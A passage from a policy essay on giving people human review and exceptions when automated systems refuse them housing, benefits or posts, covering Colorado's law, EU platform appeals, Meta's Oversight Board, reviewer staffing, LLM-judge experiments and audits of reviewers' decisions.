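Suppose a private landlord in Denver rejects a tenant after a screening program gives her a low score. Within 30 days, the landlord must tell her in plain language what part the program played and how to ask for more information. If the program used someone else's eviction, she can have the record corrected. If the eviction is hers but followed her husband's violence, she can ask for human review and point to the police reports. The law separates correcting data from reconsidering the decision, so the reviewer cannot end the review just because the data was accurate. Of the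 statutes discussed here, this one comes closest to creating a clemency channel.

But the landlord has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A company with thousands of rejected applicants could argue that reading all their files costs too much. The people refused by the most heavily automated systems could then have the weakest right to human review. The attorney general has until the day the law takes effect to issue rules on how the right works, and those rules could narrow this loophole.

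The tenant cannot sue if the landlord ignores her. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before acting. Enforcement by the attorney general may work against a company that refuses everyone a review, but it is unlikely to help one tenant who received a poor review and needs a flat this month.

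An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that largely determine access to government benefits. It gave agencies a year to start offering people affected by these systems timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Agencies can waive the memo's requirements in some cases. The memo replaced a 2024 version that had stronger duties to notify people and explain decisions. Because the memo is an instruction to officials, a person who is refused a review would have to find a separate law to sue under.

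### Appeals against deleted posts

Online platforms handle far more appeals than any of the systems discussed so far. The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to platforms of all sizes since February 2024, though small companies are exempt from most of its appeal rules. When a platform removes a post, makes it harder to find, or suspends an account, it must tell the user why and whether it used automation.

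The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform for free. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. Qualified staff must supervise the process, and the platform may not decide complaints solely by automated means. It must reverse a decision if the post broke neither the law nor its terms, or if the user's conduct did not justify the penalty. The second ground leaves some room for leniency. For example, a platform could find that one of a teacher's posts broke its rules and still decide that closing her account was excessive.

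The European Commission reported in early 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems, and that the platforms had reversed about 30 percent of them, or nearly 50 million. Like the insurers' reversal rate, this rate covers only contested decisions. The reversals still represent a lot of mistakes, even if many concerned trivial posts.

A user who loses an appeal to the platform, or prefers to skip that step, can go to an outside dispute body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide. Users pay nothing or a small fee. If the user wins, the platform must pay the body's fees and the user's reasonable costs. If the platform wins, the user does not have to cover the platform's costs unless she acted in bad faith.

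The body's ruling does not bind the platform, which must take part in good faith but can refuse to restore the post. The user can still go to court, though hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over the removal of a minor post.

According to the Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed. Appeals Centre Europe, a body based in Dublin, reported a higher rate, siding with the user in over three-quarters of the more than 1,500 decisions it had issued by September 2025. Many of these were default decisions, which the user won because the platform had not supplied the disputed post. Default decisions show that platforms were failing to cooperate, but don't show whether the platforms had misjudged the posts.

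Users choose the body and platforms pay most of the bill, so a body might attract more cases by ruling for users. To prevent this, the Act forbids bodies to link their members' pay to results, and regulators can withdraw certification. But a body that earns a fee per case may still have a reason to please the users who bring them.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up a very different kind of review before the Act existed. Its Oversight Board began taking cases in October 2020. The members, who include lawyers, journalists and former politicians, choose which user appeals and questions referred by Meta to take, looking for difficult cases that affect many people.

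In 2023 users submitted nearly 400,000 appeals to Meta's Oversight Board, which issued 53 decisions, about one for every 7,500 appeals. In around 90 percent of those decisions, the Board overturned Meta's original ruling. Since the Board picks cases where it suspects a problem, this rate is almost no evidence of how accurate Meta's rulings usually are.

Meta pays for the Board through a trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. It cannot take the money back or remove a member for an unwelcome decision. Trustees can remove members, but only for misconduct. This is better protection than Nora Pell's city would give a panel inside its housing department, though the Board will eventually need more money, and Meta can decide whether to provide it. (The trust also gave Appeals Centre Europe its start-up grant.)

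Meta has agreed to carry out the Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. It should also apply them to identical posts in a similar context where this is technically feasible. The Board's policy recommendations are only advisory, but Meta must respond to them publicly. A European user can appeal to the Board, but it will almost certainly not take her case, and the alternative is a dispute body that will take it but cannot bind the platform.

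The Board does grant exceptions. In 2021 it considered a video of Colombian protesters whose chant included a homophobic slur. Meta had removed the video under its hate speech rules. The Board agreed that the slur broke the rules but told Meta to restore the video because it was newsworthy. Meta already had an allowance for newsworthy posts, but ordinary reviewers could not apply it and users had no way to request it. Like the federal pardon office in Trump's second term, the allowance mostly helped people who could attract attention.

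### The platforms' case for automated review

Platforms argue that they cannot review appeals at this volume without automation, and the arithmetic partly supports this. Spending three minutes on each of the 165 million complaints would take 8.25 million hours, or about 2,600 full-time reviewers working for two years, which the largest companies could afford between them. But three minutes is not long enough to understand a political joke in an unfamiliar dialect. At half an hour per complaint, the platforms would need around 26,000 reviewers over the same period.

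Delay also harms users. A shop that loses its account before Christmas needs a quick decision more than a thoughtful one that arrives in February. Software can restore a post at once if it matches one that staff have already cleared, and it can put urgent complaints first. It can also spare reviewers from repeatedly looking at violent or sexual images, which damages some people's mental health.

This is a good argument for automating the easy reversals. It is a much weaker argument for automating refusals, because a second program may make the same mistakes as the first, especially if the company trained both on the same past decisions. A platform could let software grant complaints but require a person to confirm any refusal that closes an account or removes someone's income. OPTN's liver board similarly approves standard requests automatically and sends the rest to doctors. The Act does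 not require a person to confirm such refusals. It requires qualified staff to supervise complaints, but a supervisor who approves refusals in bulk might satisfy the wording.

The Board's early breast cancer case led to a better use of automation. In 2020 Instagram's software removed a Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms because it showed nipples, although the rules allowed nudity for health awareness. Meta restored the post once the Board selected the case, and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board ruled anyway, refusing the kind of settlement that had kept Robodebt out of court. It recommended that Meta improve its detection of such posts, and Meta did. Over 30 days in early 2023, the new software sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that the old software would have removed.

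## Structuring and staffing a human review channel

An agency that wants a clemency channel for its automated decisions must decide who can reach the reviewers, how fast they act, how many must agree, and who can overrule or replace them. Most of these choices depend mainly on how much of the reviewers' time the agency will pay for.

### One form, separate routes

A clerk can correct an error in Nora Pell's file in a few minutes. If she needs an exception, the reviewer has to know why the formula deducts points for evictions and have the authority to waive the deduction. An official who treats both complaints as "appeals" is likely to stop once he confirms that the record is accurate. Mixing the two also distorts the city's statistics, because staff will look for a data fault that doesn't exist if an exception is logged as a corrected error.

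The drawback of separate routes is that applicants won't know which one they need. Pell would probably write "this is wrong" in either case. Two desks could also send her back and forth, as a German credit agency and a lender can do to a borrower. The city could avoid both problems by using one form and having staff sort the petitions. A clerk who finds the record accurate would have to pass the case on instead of closing it.

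A review channel needs a rule for when to extend relief to everyone affected by the same error, because individual applicants rarely ask for that. The Australian welfare department lost the same argument about income averaging many times and treated each loss as an isolated case. An agency could require someone outside the team that runs the system to search for everyone else affected once reviewers have changed, say, five decisions for the same reason. Any such number is arbitrary, and an operator could stay below it by describing the reasons differently each time, so the reviewers should record the reasons themselves.

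### Waiting for petitions or referring cases automatically

A petition often contains facts that the agency doesn't have, such as why Pell's landlord evicted her. Relying on petitions also keeps the workload down, but mainly because most people never file one. Patients appeal about one in nine Medicare Advantage refusals, and many sub-postmasters did not appeal even after the authorities wrote inviting them to.

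Automatic referral reaches these people. The Dutch government gave every parent who applied for compensation a full assessment, and so found nearly 15,000 victims whom its quick test had missed. But most automatically referred cases would be hopeless, and a reviewer who has just read 200 correct refusals is likely to expect the next one to be correct too. The file may also lack the fact that would change the decision. A sensible compromise is to refer cases automatically when the harm is severe or the formula has a known blind spot. Pell's city could refer any refusal based on an eviction, and have someone phone the applicant to ask what happened.

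### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose an agency makes one million automated decisions a year and 5 percent, or 50,000, are refusals. If 10 percent of the people refused ask for a review, reviewers have 5,000 cases. At two hours each, the cases take 10,000 hours. A reviewer who spends 1,500 hours a year on casework can do 750 of them, so the agency needs about seven reviewers.

| Who gets a review | Reviews a year | Reviewers needed at two hours each | Reviewers needed at three hours each |
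|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of those refused | 5,000 | 7 | 10 |
| 50% of those refused | 25,000 | 33 | 50 |
| Everyone refused | 50,000 | 67 | 100 |

If a reviewer costs $150,000 a year, including an office and support staff, the arrangements in the table cost about $1 to $15 for each of the million decisions. Even $15 is modest for a decision about someone's home, though not for one about a deleted post. Two hours is enough time to read a housing file and call the applicant, but far too little to reinvestigate a conviction. Having a panel of three each read the whole file would triple all these figures.

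### Chatbots and the number of appeals

An agency that budgets for 10 percent of people to seek review assumes that the other 90 percent will give up, but AI has made it easier to seek review. Australia's Fair Work Commission, a tribunal for workplace disputes, used to receive a little over 30,000 cases a year. It received about 44,000 in 2024–25 and expected at least 50,000 the following year, as Tomlinson and Meers report in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?* (2026). Its president, Adam Hatcher, called it "the only reasonable inference" that AI was the main cause. AI-generated language in the applications was the first clue, according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*.

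American federal courts show a similar pattern. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) finds that, excluding prisoners' cases, the number of civil cases with a self-represented party rose 62 percent between the 2019 and 2025 fiscal years, while the number in which everyone had a lawyer fell 3 percent. The self-represented share had stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 percent from 2005 to 2022.

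It is harder to show that AI caused the whole increase. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) tested complaints by self-represented plaintiffs for signs of AI drafting. In the two case categories studied, about 14 percent of the freely written complaints filed since ChatGPT's release showed such signs, after a correction for false positives. That share looks too low to explain all of the growth, although people can also ask a chatbot for advice and then write the complaint themselves. Self-representation also became less common in Social Security and immigration cases, which are among the closest federal equivalents to an appeal against a welfare agency.

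The British evidence is also mixed. Guy and Tomlinson (2026), in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, count 2,630 applications for judicial review in England and Wales in the first half of 2026. At that pace, the year's total would be 44 percent higher than in 2025. The judge in charge of the court suspects that people without lawyers are using AI. But IFS's *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* dates the growth in the much larger backlog of administrative appeals to 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

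Some of the extra cases are weak. Cohen-Sasson found that courts dismissed 61 percent of the complaints with signs of AI drafting and 54 percent of the others. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026) reports that the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, handled 54 percent more complaints in 2025 but opened only 19 percent more inquiries. The share of complaints that led to an inquiry therefore fell from about 18 to 14 percent. But PHSO's *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* (2025) reports that British ombudsmen still uphold between 71 and 86 percent of the complaints they investigate, although their caseloads grew by 16 to 42 percent in two years. This suggests that many of the new complaints were valid.

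AI can also make each case take longer. Minutes from the Administrative Court User Group (2026) record a complaint that AI-written submissions take court lawyers longer to prepare and judges longer to decide. Australia's financial complaints body told Capital Brief that AI-written complaints may contain irrelevant material or inapplicable legal arguments (*AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system*). If the agency in the table received 70 percent more petitions, the growth Hatcher expected over three years, it would need 11 reviewers instead of seven. If each case also took three hours, it would need 17.

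Appeals could grow much more where few people appeal now. *AI vs. AI* (Vollers, 2025) describes companies and charities that offer American patients AI tools for fighting insurers' refusals. If patients appealed half of the 4.1 million Medicare Advantage refusals in a year, insurers would face about two million appeals instead of 470,000.

*Mopping up AI Slop* (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, 2026) reports that the Fair Work Commission now requires people who use AI to prepare documents to disclose it and verify the content. This may reduce the number of invented precedents, but it won't do much to reduce the number of submissions. A short form that asks for specific facts would save reviewers more time, because it leaves a chatbot less room for legal argument. The form also needs one open question, or it will leave out the same things the formula did.

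### Stays and scarce places

When an agency wants to end a sick person's care or evict a family, it should wait for the reviewer's decision, because a later ruling can't undo the harm. Some people will then ask for a review just to gain time. If the agency keeps paying a benefit during the review and then wins, the applicant may also have to repay several months of benefits. A short deadline for the reviewer limits both problems without making it harder to apply for a review.

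A stay does not help someone who stays where he is when refused, such as in prison or on a waiting list. Granting relief first and checking later would help him, but if places are scarce, a mistake deprives someone else of one. This happened when hearts went to patients whose exceptions a board later denied. Pell's city could instead hold a flat empty for the week a review takes. This would cost a week's rent, but neither Pell nor the next person on the list would lose the flat before the reviewer had compared their cases.

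### One reviewer or three

A single reviewer is quick and inexpensive and, as Hamilton argued, can't hide behind colleagues. But the applicant's chances depend on who gets the case. Requiring a panel to be unanimous gives its harshest member a veto, and the experience of Pennsylvania's life prisoners suggests that this rule should be rare.

An agency could also let a single reviewer grant a petition but require a second to confirm any refusal. Suppose each reviewer, judging independently, has an 80 percent chance of favouring a strong case and a 20 percent chance of favouring a weak one.

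| Who must agree | Strong case succeeds | Weak case succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 20% |
| Either of two can grant | 96% | 36% |
| Two of three | 90% | 10% |
| All three | 51% | 1% |

Letting either of two reviewers grant relief suits appeals over closed accounts or benefit debts, where a mistaken grant costs the operator some money. A majority of three is better at telling strong cases from weak ones, so it suits decisions about scarce flats or early release, where a mistaken grant harms other people. Britain's Criminal Cases Review Commission makes relief harder to grant than either rule does, since a referral takes at least three commissioners and a refusal only one. That is hard to justify when a referral only sends the case to a court.

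### Authority, tenure and money

The case for giving reviewers only advisory power is that someone accountable should make the final decision. Voters can remove a governor who releases the wrong prisoner, but they can't remove a board member. An operator may also know about drawbacks that reviewers can't see. But an operator can ignore advice without explaining why, as Washington's governor has largely done with recommended commutations.

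For most automated decisions, it makes sense for reviewers' decisions on individual cases to bind the operator and for their views on the rule to be advisory. The city would have to comply if reviewers gave Pell her points back. If they said the formula treats abused women unfairly, the city would have to reply in public but could disagree, because changing the formula affects every applicant and elected officials should answer for it. A city that thinks a binding decision is wrong should have to challenge it openly before a court or tribunal, which the Australian department avoided doing.

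Giving reviewers binding authority achieves little if the operator can replace them, as Connecticut's governor did. Fixed terms prevent this but also protect poor reviewers, so terms of about five years seem better than ten. Terms should be staggered so that one governor or chief executive can't appoint most of the panel at once.

An operator can also underfund a review channel without removing anyone. The budget should therefore come from elsewhere, such as a legislature, although Congress refused the extra positions that Obama wanted for the pardon office. Another source is a levy on refusals. At $20 each, the 50,000 refusals in the example would raise $1 million, about the cost of seven reviewers. The levy would raise more if the system refused more people, and $20 is too little to make an operator approve bad applications. But it would not raise more if more people asked for review, so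 an outside body would need the power to increase the rate.

### Who should sit on the panel

Some cases need experts. Staff at the criminal review commission misjudged the DNA evidence in Andrew Malkinson's case, and a panel of generalists would be no better at reading a liver scan. But experts often share the assumptions of the people who designed the system. Lay members, like the nurse and the engineer on South Carolina's board, are better placed to ask why a rule exists. Their judgment is most useful on questions of hardship, where a statistician has no special authority.

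People who have been through the system know things that neither group does. A former welfare claimant may realise that people often miss appointments because they missed a bus. She may also be too generous to people like herself, or too hard on them because she managed without help. Experience doesn't guarantee independence either. Alice Marie Johnson, Trump's pardon czar, is a former prisoner who owes her freedom and her job to him. For Pell's case, a reasonable panel would have a housing officer from another city, a lay member and a former tenant of subsidised housing.

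All reviewers need training in what the formula measures and, above all, what it leaves out. They also need enough time. The pardon office found 100 part-time helpers less useful than 20 full-time staff would have been. A reviewer with a quota of 30 cases a day will accept the computer's decision because disagreeing takes longer.

Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override but nothing for agreement, which makes agreeing easier. Protecting reviewers from dismissal, as the EU's platform work law does, won't remove the pressure to agree. An agency that wants real review should require equally detailed reasons for agreeing and for overriding.

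### Green's case against relying on oversight

Even a well-staffed panel might do harm if it makes a bad system look acceptable. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents that give people a role in supervising these algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require.

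Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and scrutinise its output less. It leads people to miss a problem because the system gave no warning, or to follow bad advice despite evidence against it. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Explanations, which many laws require, can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations. A score can also change people's priorities. In simulated cases, judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to risk after seeing a risk assessment.

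Green also argues that ineffective oversight protects the algorithm. Austria's employment service promoted its algorithm as objective and precise but, when the public objected, described it as a mere "second opinion". Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Pell's city could use a review panel in the same way, citing it to answer every criticism of the formula and blaming the panel for every bad result.

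He would instead require an agency to justify its algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to win public approval before using it. If the algorithm ignores something essential, the agency should change it or stop using it.

Automation bias can't fully explain how people use scores, because the bail judges discussed earlier often departed from theirs. Green accepts this, and says that people both defer to scores and override them when they shouldn't. He also acknowledges a study in which child-abuse hotline staff in Pennsylvania noticed when scores were badly wrong.

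Second, much of this evidence concerns people who see a score while making a routine prediction. A clemency reviewer reads a petition that may contain new facts, and often has to decide whether a rule fits or a burden is too heavy, rather than predict what someone will do. Green is sceptical of review on request too. He rightly says that it puts the burden on people already harmed. His claim that the reviewers will decide badly may be true, but it relies mainly on the studies of routine decisions, which don't show it.

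Third, his remedy would still leave cases that the formula misjudges. Pell's city could hold public hearings, win approval for its formula and still deduct 15 points from a woman whose husband caused her eviction. Telling the city to improve the formula repeats Beccaria's advice and has the same limit, because nobody can foresee every case.

None of this answers Green's point about legitimacy. The best response is to require the city to justify its formula as if the panel did not exist. The city shouldn't use a formula that is acceptable only because someone might correct it later.

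Green also mentions a promising way to reduce deference by having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. Pell's reviewer would know the formula had refused her, but could read her letter and write down a provisional view before learning whether she had scored 53 or 23. This takes slightly longer, and the reviewer still needs the full calculation before making a final decision.

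### Could a model be the reviewer?

Operators will be tempted to let a language model decide petitions, because it can read every one in full at little cost. Experiments by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran suggest that it would be good at applying rules but might be poor at departing from them.

*Judge AI* tested GPT-4o on a war-crimes appeal in which the defendant either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation or publicly mocked the tribunal. These facts had no bearing on the legal question. When precedent supported the sympathetic defendant's conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs, while the human judges upheld it about 40 percent of the time. Telling the model to consider sympathy only made it stop responding to precedent, and asking it to consider remorse didn't help either.

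In a later experiment, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a more ordinary case that 61 federal judges had already decided. A woman was seriously injured as a passenger in a friend's car. Nebraska law would give her $750,000 for pain, disfigurement and similar losses, while Kansas law capped the award at $250,000. The judges had to decide which state's law applied. Some had to follow a fixed rule, which pointed to the state where the crash happened, and others had a looser standard, which pointed to the state where both people lived.

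GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, and the judges did so 52 percent of the time. This time, sympathy for one side or the other had no significant effect on the model or the judges. But the judges seemed to dislike the cap. The law required it in 46 percent of their cases and they applied it in 31 percent, with a wider gap under the looser standard. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges were trying to do justice to a badly injured woman. They also doubt that the looser standard had only one right answer. If it had more than one, the 52 percent figure understates the judges' accuracy.

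In repeat tests with other models, Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law every time, while GPT-4o and two Llama models showed some of the judges' reluctance to apply the cap. The most capable models tested were therefore the least likely to depart from the law.

This makes a model attractive for checking errors, where Pell wants someone to apply the formula correctly. It also suggests that a model would be less suited to deciding exceptions, but the experiments don't settle this. In both, the model had to decide a point of law on which sympathy was irrelevant by design. It wasn't told to find cases that a rule didn't fit, or given criteria for mercy. A newer model with those instructions might do much better, and an agency could test one on old petitions that experienced reviewers had already decided.

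Even if a model did well on that test, whoever chooses it and writes its instructions could make it stricter overnight, without having to replace anyone in public as Connecticut's governor did. A single model would also repeat its blind spots in every case, whereas a petitioner misunderstood by one human reviewer may have better luck with another. Posner and Saran doubt that voters would accept being judged by a machine they can't influence through appointments. For now, a model could grant petitions that meet clear published criteria, and people could decide the rest.

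### Finding people who never applied

A safer use for AI is to search for people who might deserve relief and flag them for a reviewer. Obama's clemency initiative overlooked hundreds of promising candidates whom a simple database search might have found. A language model could also search the text of a file for information not recorded in any database field, such as a judge's remark at sentencing that the law required an excessive term.

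Suppose that 2,000 of the 50,000 people refused by the agency in the earlier example deserve an exception. A search tool finds 1,400 of them and also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 48,000, which is 2,400 people. Reviewers then read 3,800 files, more than a third of which are good cases. At two hours per file, this takes about five reviewers, compared with 67 to read all 50,000. The figures are invented, but they show that even a fairly inaccurate tool can be useful when a person checks its suggestions. The tool would still miss 600 people, so they must be able to petition, and reviewers should not count the lack of a flag against them.

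The search should look for people who meet stated criteria rather than people who resemble past recipients. A model trained on George W. Bush's pardons would probably learn to favour married white applicants. Privacy also limits the search. To find Pell, the tool would need police records of the calls about her husband, and many women would not want a housing office to have such records. The city could ask for permission on the application form, or tell everyone refused over an eviction that its circumstances may matter.

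A model could also group petitions by the reason behind them. A model could have read all the tribunal decisions that the Australian department's appeals branch said it had no time to read, and reported that tribunal members kept rejecting income averaging, although someone would still have had to act on the report.

Summaries of individual files are riskier, because a reviewer may never learn what the summary left out. Clarence Aaron waited five more years for his commutation after officials misreported the views in his file. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that screen design affects how judges use a model's output. For petitions, the screen could show the relevant passages from the file instead of a verdict, with a link to each original page. The applicant should see the same summary before anyone decides, as applicants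 to Ford's clemency board did in 1975.

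## Auditing exceptions without abolishing discretion

If nobody checks who gets exceptions, a reviewer can favour people with connections, or refuse almost everyone, without outsiders knowing. But if reviewers have to defend every exception in court, they may find it safer to grant none. An agency can limit both problems by leaving individual decisions to the reviewers and auditing the pattern across hundreds of decisions.

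The US Constitution gives the president no standard for granting clemency, as Larkin (2020) notes in *Guiding Presidential Clemency Decision Making*. Officials who expect a pardon have less reason to obey the law, and the Cato Institute (2026) warns that presidents could use clemency to systematically weaken criminal accountability in the executive branch, which would be worse than favouritism.

### Why lawyers came to distrust mercy

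Barkow (2008) argues in *The Ascent of the Administrative State and the Demise of Mercy* that harsh politics only partly explains why clemency became rare. As government agencies gained power over matters such as housing subsidies and pollution, the law imposed procedures on them meant to stop officials from rewarding friends and punishing enemies. Lawyers came to see unreviewable discretion over individual cases as "the very definition of lawlessness" and to rely on courts alone to prevent unfair uses of the law. Clemency conflicts with both attitudes, because a governor with no legal training can grant it and nobody can appeal. Jury nullification, in which jurors acquit a defendant despite strong evidence of guilt, conflicts with them too.

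According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Death of Mercy*, Barkow objects that writing procedures for mercy would defeat the purpose of discretion, which exists because nobody can anticipate every case.

Clemency has declined. Barkow and Osler (2015), in *Restructuring Clemency*, calculate that John F. Kennedy granted 40.9 percent of the petitions he ruled on or closed, Ronald Reagan 12.6 percent and George W. Bush 1.65 percent. But the timing doesn't fit Barkow's explanation very well. Federal agencies grew enormously from the 1930s, yet presidents from Franklin Roosevelt to Jimmy Carter still granted clemency to more than 200 people a year, according to Novak (2016), in *Transparency and Comparative Executive Clemency*. The steep fall came later, when career prosecutors gained control of the advice presidents received. Prosecutors can still decline to charge someone without giving reasons,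 and lawyers seem to tolerate that. Barkow's argument may therefore better explain why so few people defended the pardon power than why it shrank.

Her warning still matters for Nora Pell's city. If the city's lawyers treat all exceptions to the housing formula as legal risks, the reviewers will soon learn to refuse them.

### What a court can check

*Compelling Mercy* (Kobil, 2012) makes a qualified case for letting judges review clemency, because little else stops an executive who discriminates by race or ignores legally required procedure. Its most striking example comes from Mississippi, where Harry Bostick was seeking a pardon for his third drunk-driving offence when he was arrested over a crash that killed an 18-year-old waitress. Three months later, Governor Haley Barbour pardoned him for the earlier offence. Barbour had also apparently failed to ensure that applicants published notice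 of their petitions, as the state constitution required, but the Mississippi Supreme Court held that it could not set aside his pardons on that ground.

Hamilton's argument for a single decider counts against judicial review, because a governor who expects judges to correct mistakes may take less care. Kobil replies that officials already share the work, and that review has not made governors timid. Ohio's courts can void a grant of clemency, yet from 1976 to 2012 its governors commuted 16 death sentences while the state executed 48 people. California's courts cannot review the governor's decision, and no governor there commuted a death sentence in that period. The comparison covers only two states, and California carried out just 13 executions, so its governors rarely had to decide.

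Judges have also used the power sparingly. In 1994 Ohio's supreme court voided one pardon because Governor Richard Celeste had skipped a required step, but left his much more controversial death-row commutations in place.

Judicial review does far less for someone whose petition fails. A judge can cancel a pardon but can't order a president to grant one. The US Supreme Court's minimal protection for death-row petitioners, described earlier, rarely helps. In one of the few successful cases, *Young v. Hayes* (2000), a federal appeals court ruled for a condemned man after a city attorney threatened to fire a lawyer on her staff who wanted to give the governor information about his case. Because American judges can take clemency away more easily than they can provide it, judicial review could make it rarer overall.

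Courts in several other common-law countries review clemency refusals more closely. Novak describes a 2000 case from Jamaica, whose final court of appeal is the Privy Council in London. The Privy Council held that judges may check whether the governor general consulted the mercy committee, whether its members were qualified and whether they considered the required information, but may not decide whether the prisoner deserves mercy. South Africa's Constitutional Court requires the president to decide applications rationally, in good faith and without delay. India's Supreme Court has sent cases back because a governor decided mechanically or considered something irrelevant.

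Limited judicial review is a good model for a clemency channel. A judge could order Pell's reviewers to read the police reports they had overlooked, but couldn't tell them how much weight to give a husband's abuse. Such a review would have helped Clarence Aaron, whose file misreported what officials thought of his petition. It wouldn't help anyone facing a panel that reads every page and always refuses, so the city also needs audits.

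### Reasons for grants and refusals

Novak argues that openness discourages favouritism and may protect an executive from a backlash over one bad pardon. Twenty-seven American states require governors to report their clemency decisions to the legislature. Arkansas and Colorado require reasons for pardons, and the prime minister of Tuvalu must explain each grant to parliament. Most of his evidence is about what laws require, so it can't show whether open systems make better decisions.

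The rules he describes also tend to require officials to explain grants. An official who must publicly defend every grant but can refuse without explanation has a reason to refuse. A clemency channel should require reasons of similar length for grants and refusals.

Publicity can also hurt applicants. In Louisiana, a person seeking clemency must advertise the petition three times in a local newspaper, and the pardon board meets in public. South Dakota has a better compromise, which is to seal both the conviction and the pardon when an applicant is pardoned after a public hearing before the board. The public can still watch the decision, but the conviction doesn't stay on the public record permanently.

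### Comparing reviewers with similar files

The reasons given for individual decisions won't show that one reviewer is three times as strict as another. Four audits can find problems like this. The numbers used to explain them are illustrative unless a study is named.

For the first audit, a computer randomly assigns petitions of the same type to reviewers. With enough petitions, every reviewer gets about the same mix of strong and weak ones. Suppose each reviewer decides 400 petitions and the average grant rate is 20 percent. The standard error, which measures how much a reviewer's rate would typically vary by luck, is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 400), or 2 percentage points. A reviewer who grants 30 percent is five standard errors above average, a gap that luck would almost never produce.

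Small samples are much less informative. If each reviewer decides 50 files, the standard error of a reviewer's grant rate is nearly 6 percentage points. Among 20 equally lenient reviewers, there would be about a 70 percent chance that at least one granted 30 percent or more by luck alone.

Random assignment is the important step because without it, reviewers can always say that their cases were different, as the regional liver boards could. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, compared American asylum judges who worked in the same courthouses and drew from largely the same pool of cases. Among Colombian applicants in Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5 percent and another to 88 percent.

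The audit shows that reviewers differ but not which of them is right. The reviewer at 30 percent may be careless, or may be the only one who calls applicants. The city should read a sample of that reviewer's files and discuss them with the whole panel, rather than tell everyone to stay near 20 percent, which would replace discretion with a quota.

### Deciding the same petition twice

Two reviewers can each grant 20 percent of petitions and still disagree about which ones to grant. To measure how often they disagree, an auditor draws a random sample of decided files, removes the decision and the first reviewer's notes, and gives each file to a second reviewer. Suppose an audit of 200 petitions produces the following results.

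| | Second reviewer grants | Second reviewer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer grants | 20 | 20 |
| First reviewer refuses | 20 | 140 |

The two reviewers agree on 160 of the 200 petitions, or 80 percent, but the second would have refused half of those the first granted. Two people who each granted 20 percent of petitions by drawing lots would agree 68 percent of the time, mostly on refusals. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible. Here kappa is (80 − 68) ÷ (100 − 68), or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

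An insurer tried something similar with its underwriters, who price policies. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein report that executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10 percent. The median difference was 55 percent.

Reasonable people weigh remorse and illness differently, so the agency should not aim for perfect agreement about mercy. But two clerks should nearly always agree about errors, such as whether an eviction record belongs to Nora Pell or to someone else with her name. The agency should therefore report agreement separately for errors, exceptions and mercy. Reviewers can also agree because they all make the same mistake, so an outsider should sometimes act as the second reviewer.

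### Checking refusals that nobody appealed

The first two audits cover only people who asked for review. As with the Medicare Advantage appeals, a high reversal rate doesn't show how many other refusals were wrong. If a system refuses 100,000 people, and 8,000 of the 10,000 who appeal win, these audits don't cover the other 90,000 refusals.

An auditor draws 500 refusals at random from the other 90,000, which nobody appealed, and has reviewers decide them afresh. If 150 prove wrong, the error rate is 30 percent, which implies about 27,000 errors among the 90,000, with a plausible range of roughly 23,000 to 31,000 because of sampling error. If all 8,000 reversals were correct and the 2,000 failed appeals were rightly refused, the system made about 35,000 errors and appeals fixed 23 percent of them. At two hours a file, the audit takes 1,000 hours, less than one reviewer's annual casework.

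The Administrative Conference of the United States advises federal agencies on procedure. Its *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021) also describes sampling more heavily from cases with known problems, such as refusals based on an eviction. This finds more errors per file but can miss problems that nobody suspects, so an agency should keep some of the sample purely random. The health department's inspector general used this kind of audit on Medicare Advantage refusals and got the 13 percent figure discussed earlier.

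An auditor who reads only the file will find errors such as a misrecorded eviction, but will miss circumstances that were never recorded, such as a violent husband. To estimate how many people needed exceptions, someone has to contact the people in the sample. People the system wrongly refused should then get relief, even though they never asked for it.

### Who gets the exceptions

The fourth audit compares grant rates between groups of applicants. Suppose reviewers grant 30 percent of 1,000 petitions prepared by lawyers and 15 percent of 4,000 others. With so many petitions, luck can't explain the gap. It could arise because lawyers choose strong cases, because they gather better evidence, or because reviewers trust a petition more when it comes on a law firm's letterhead.

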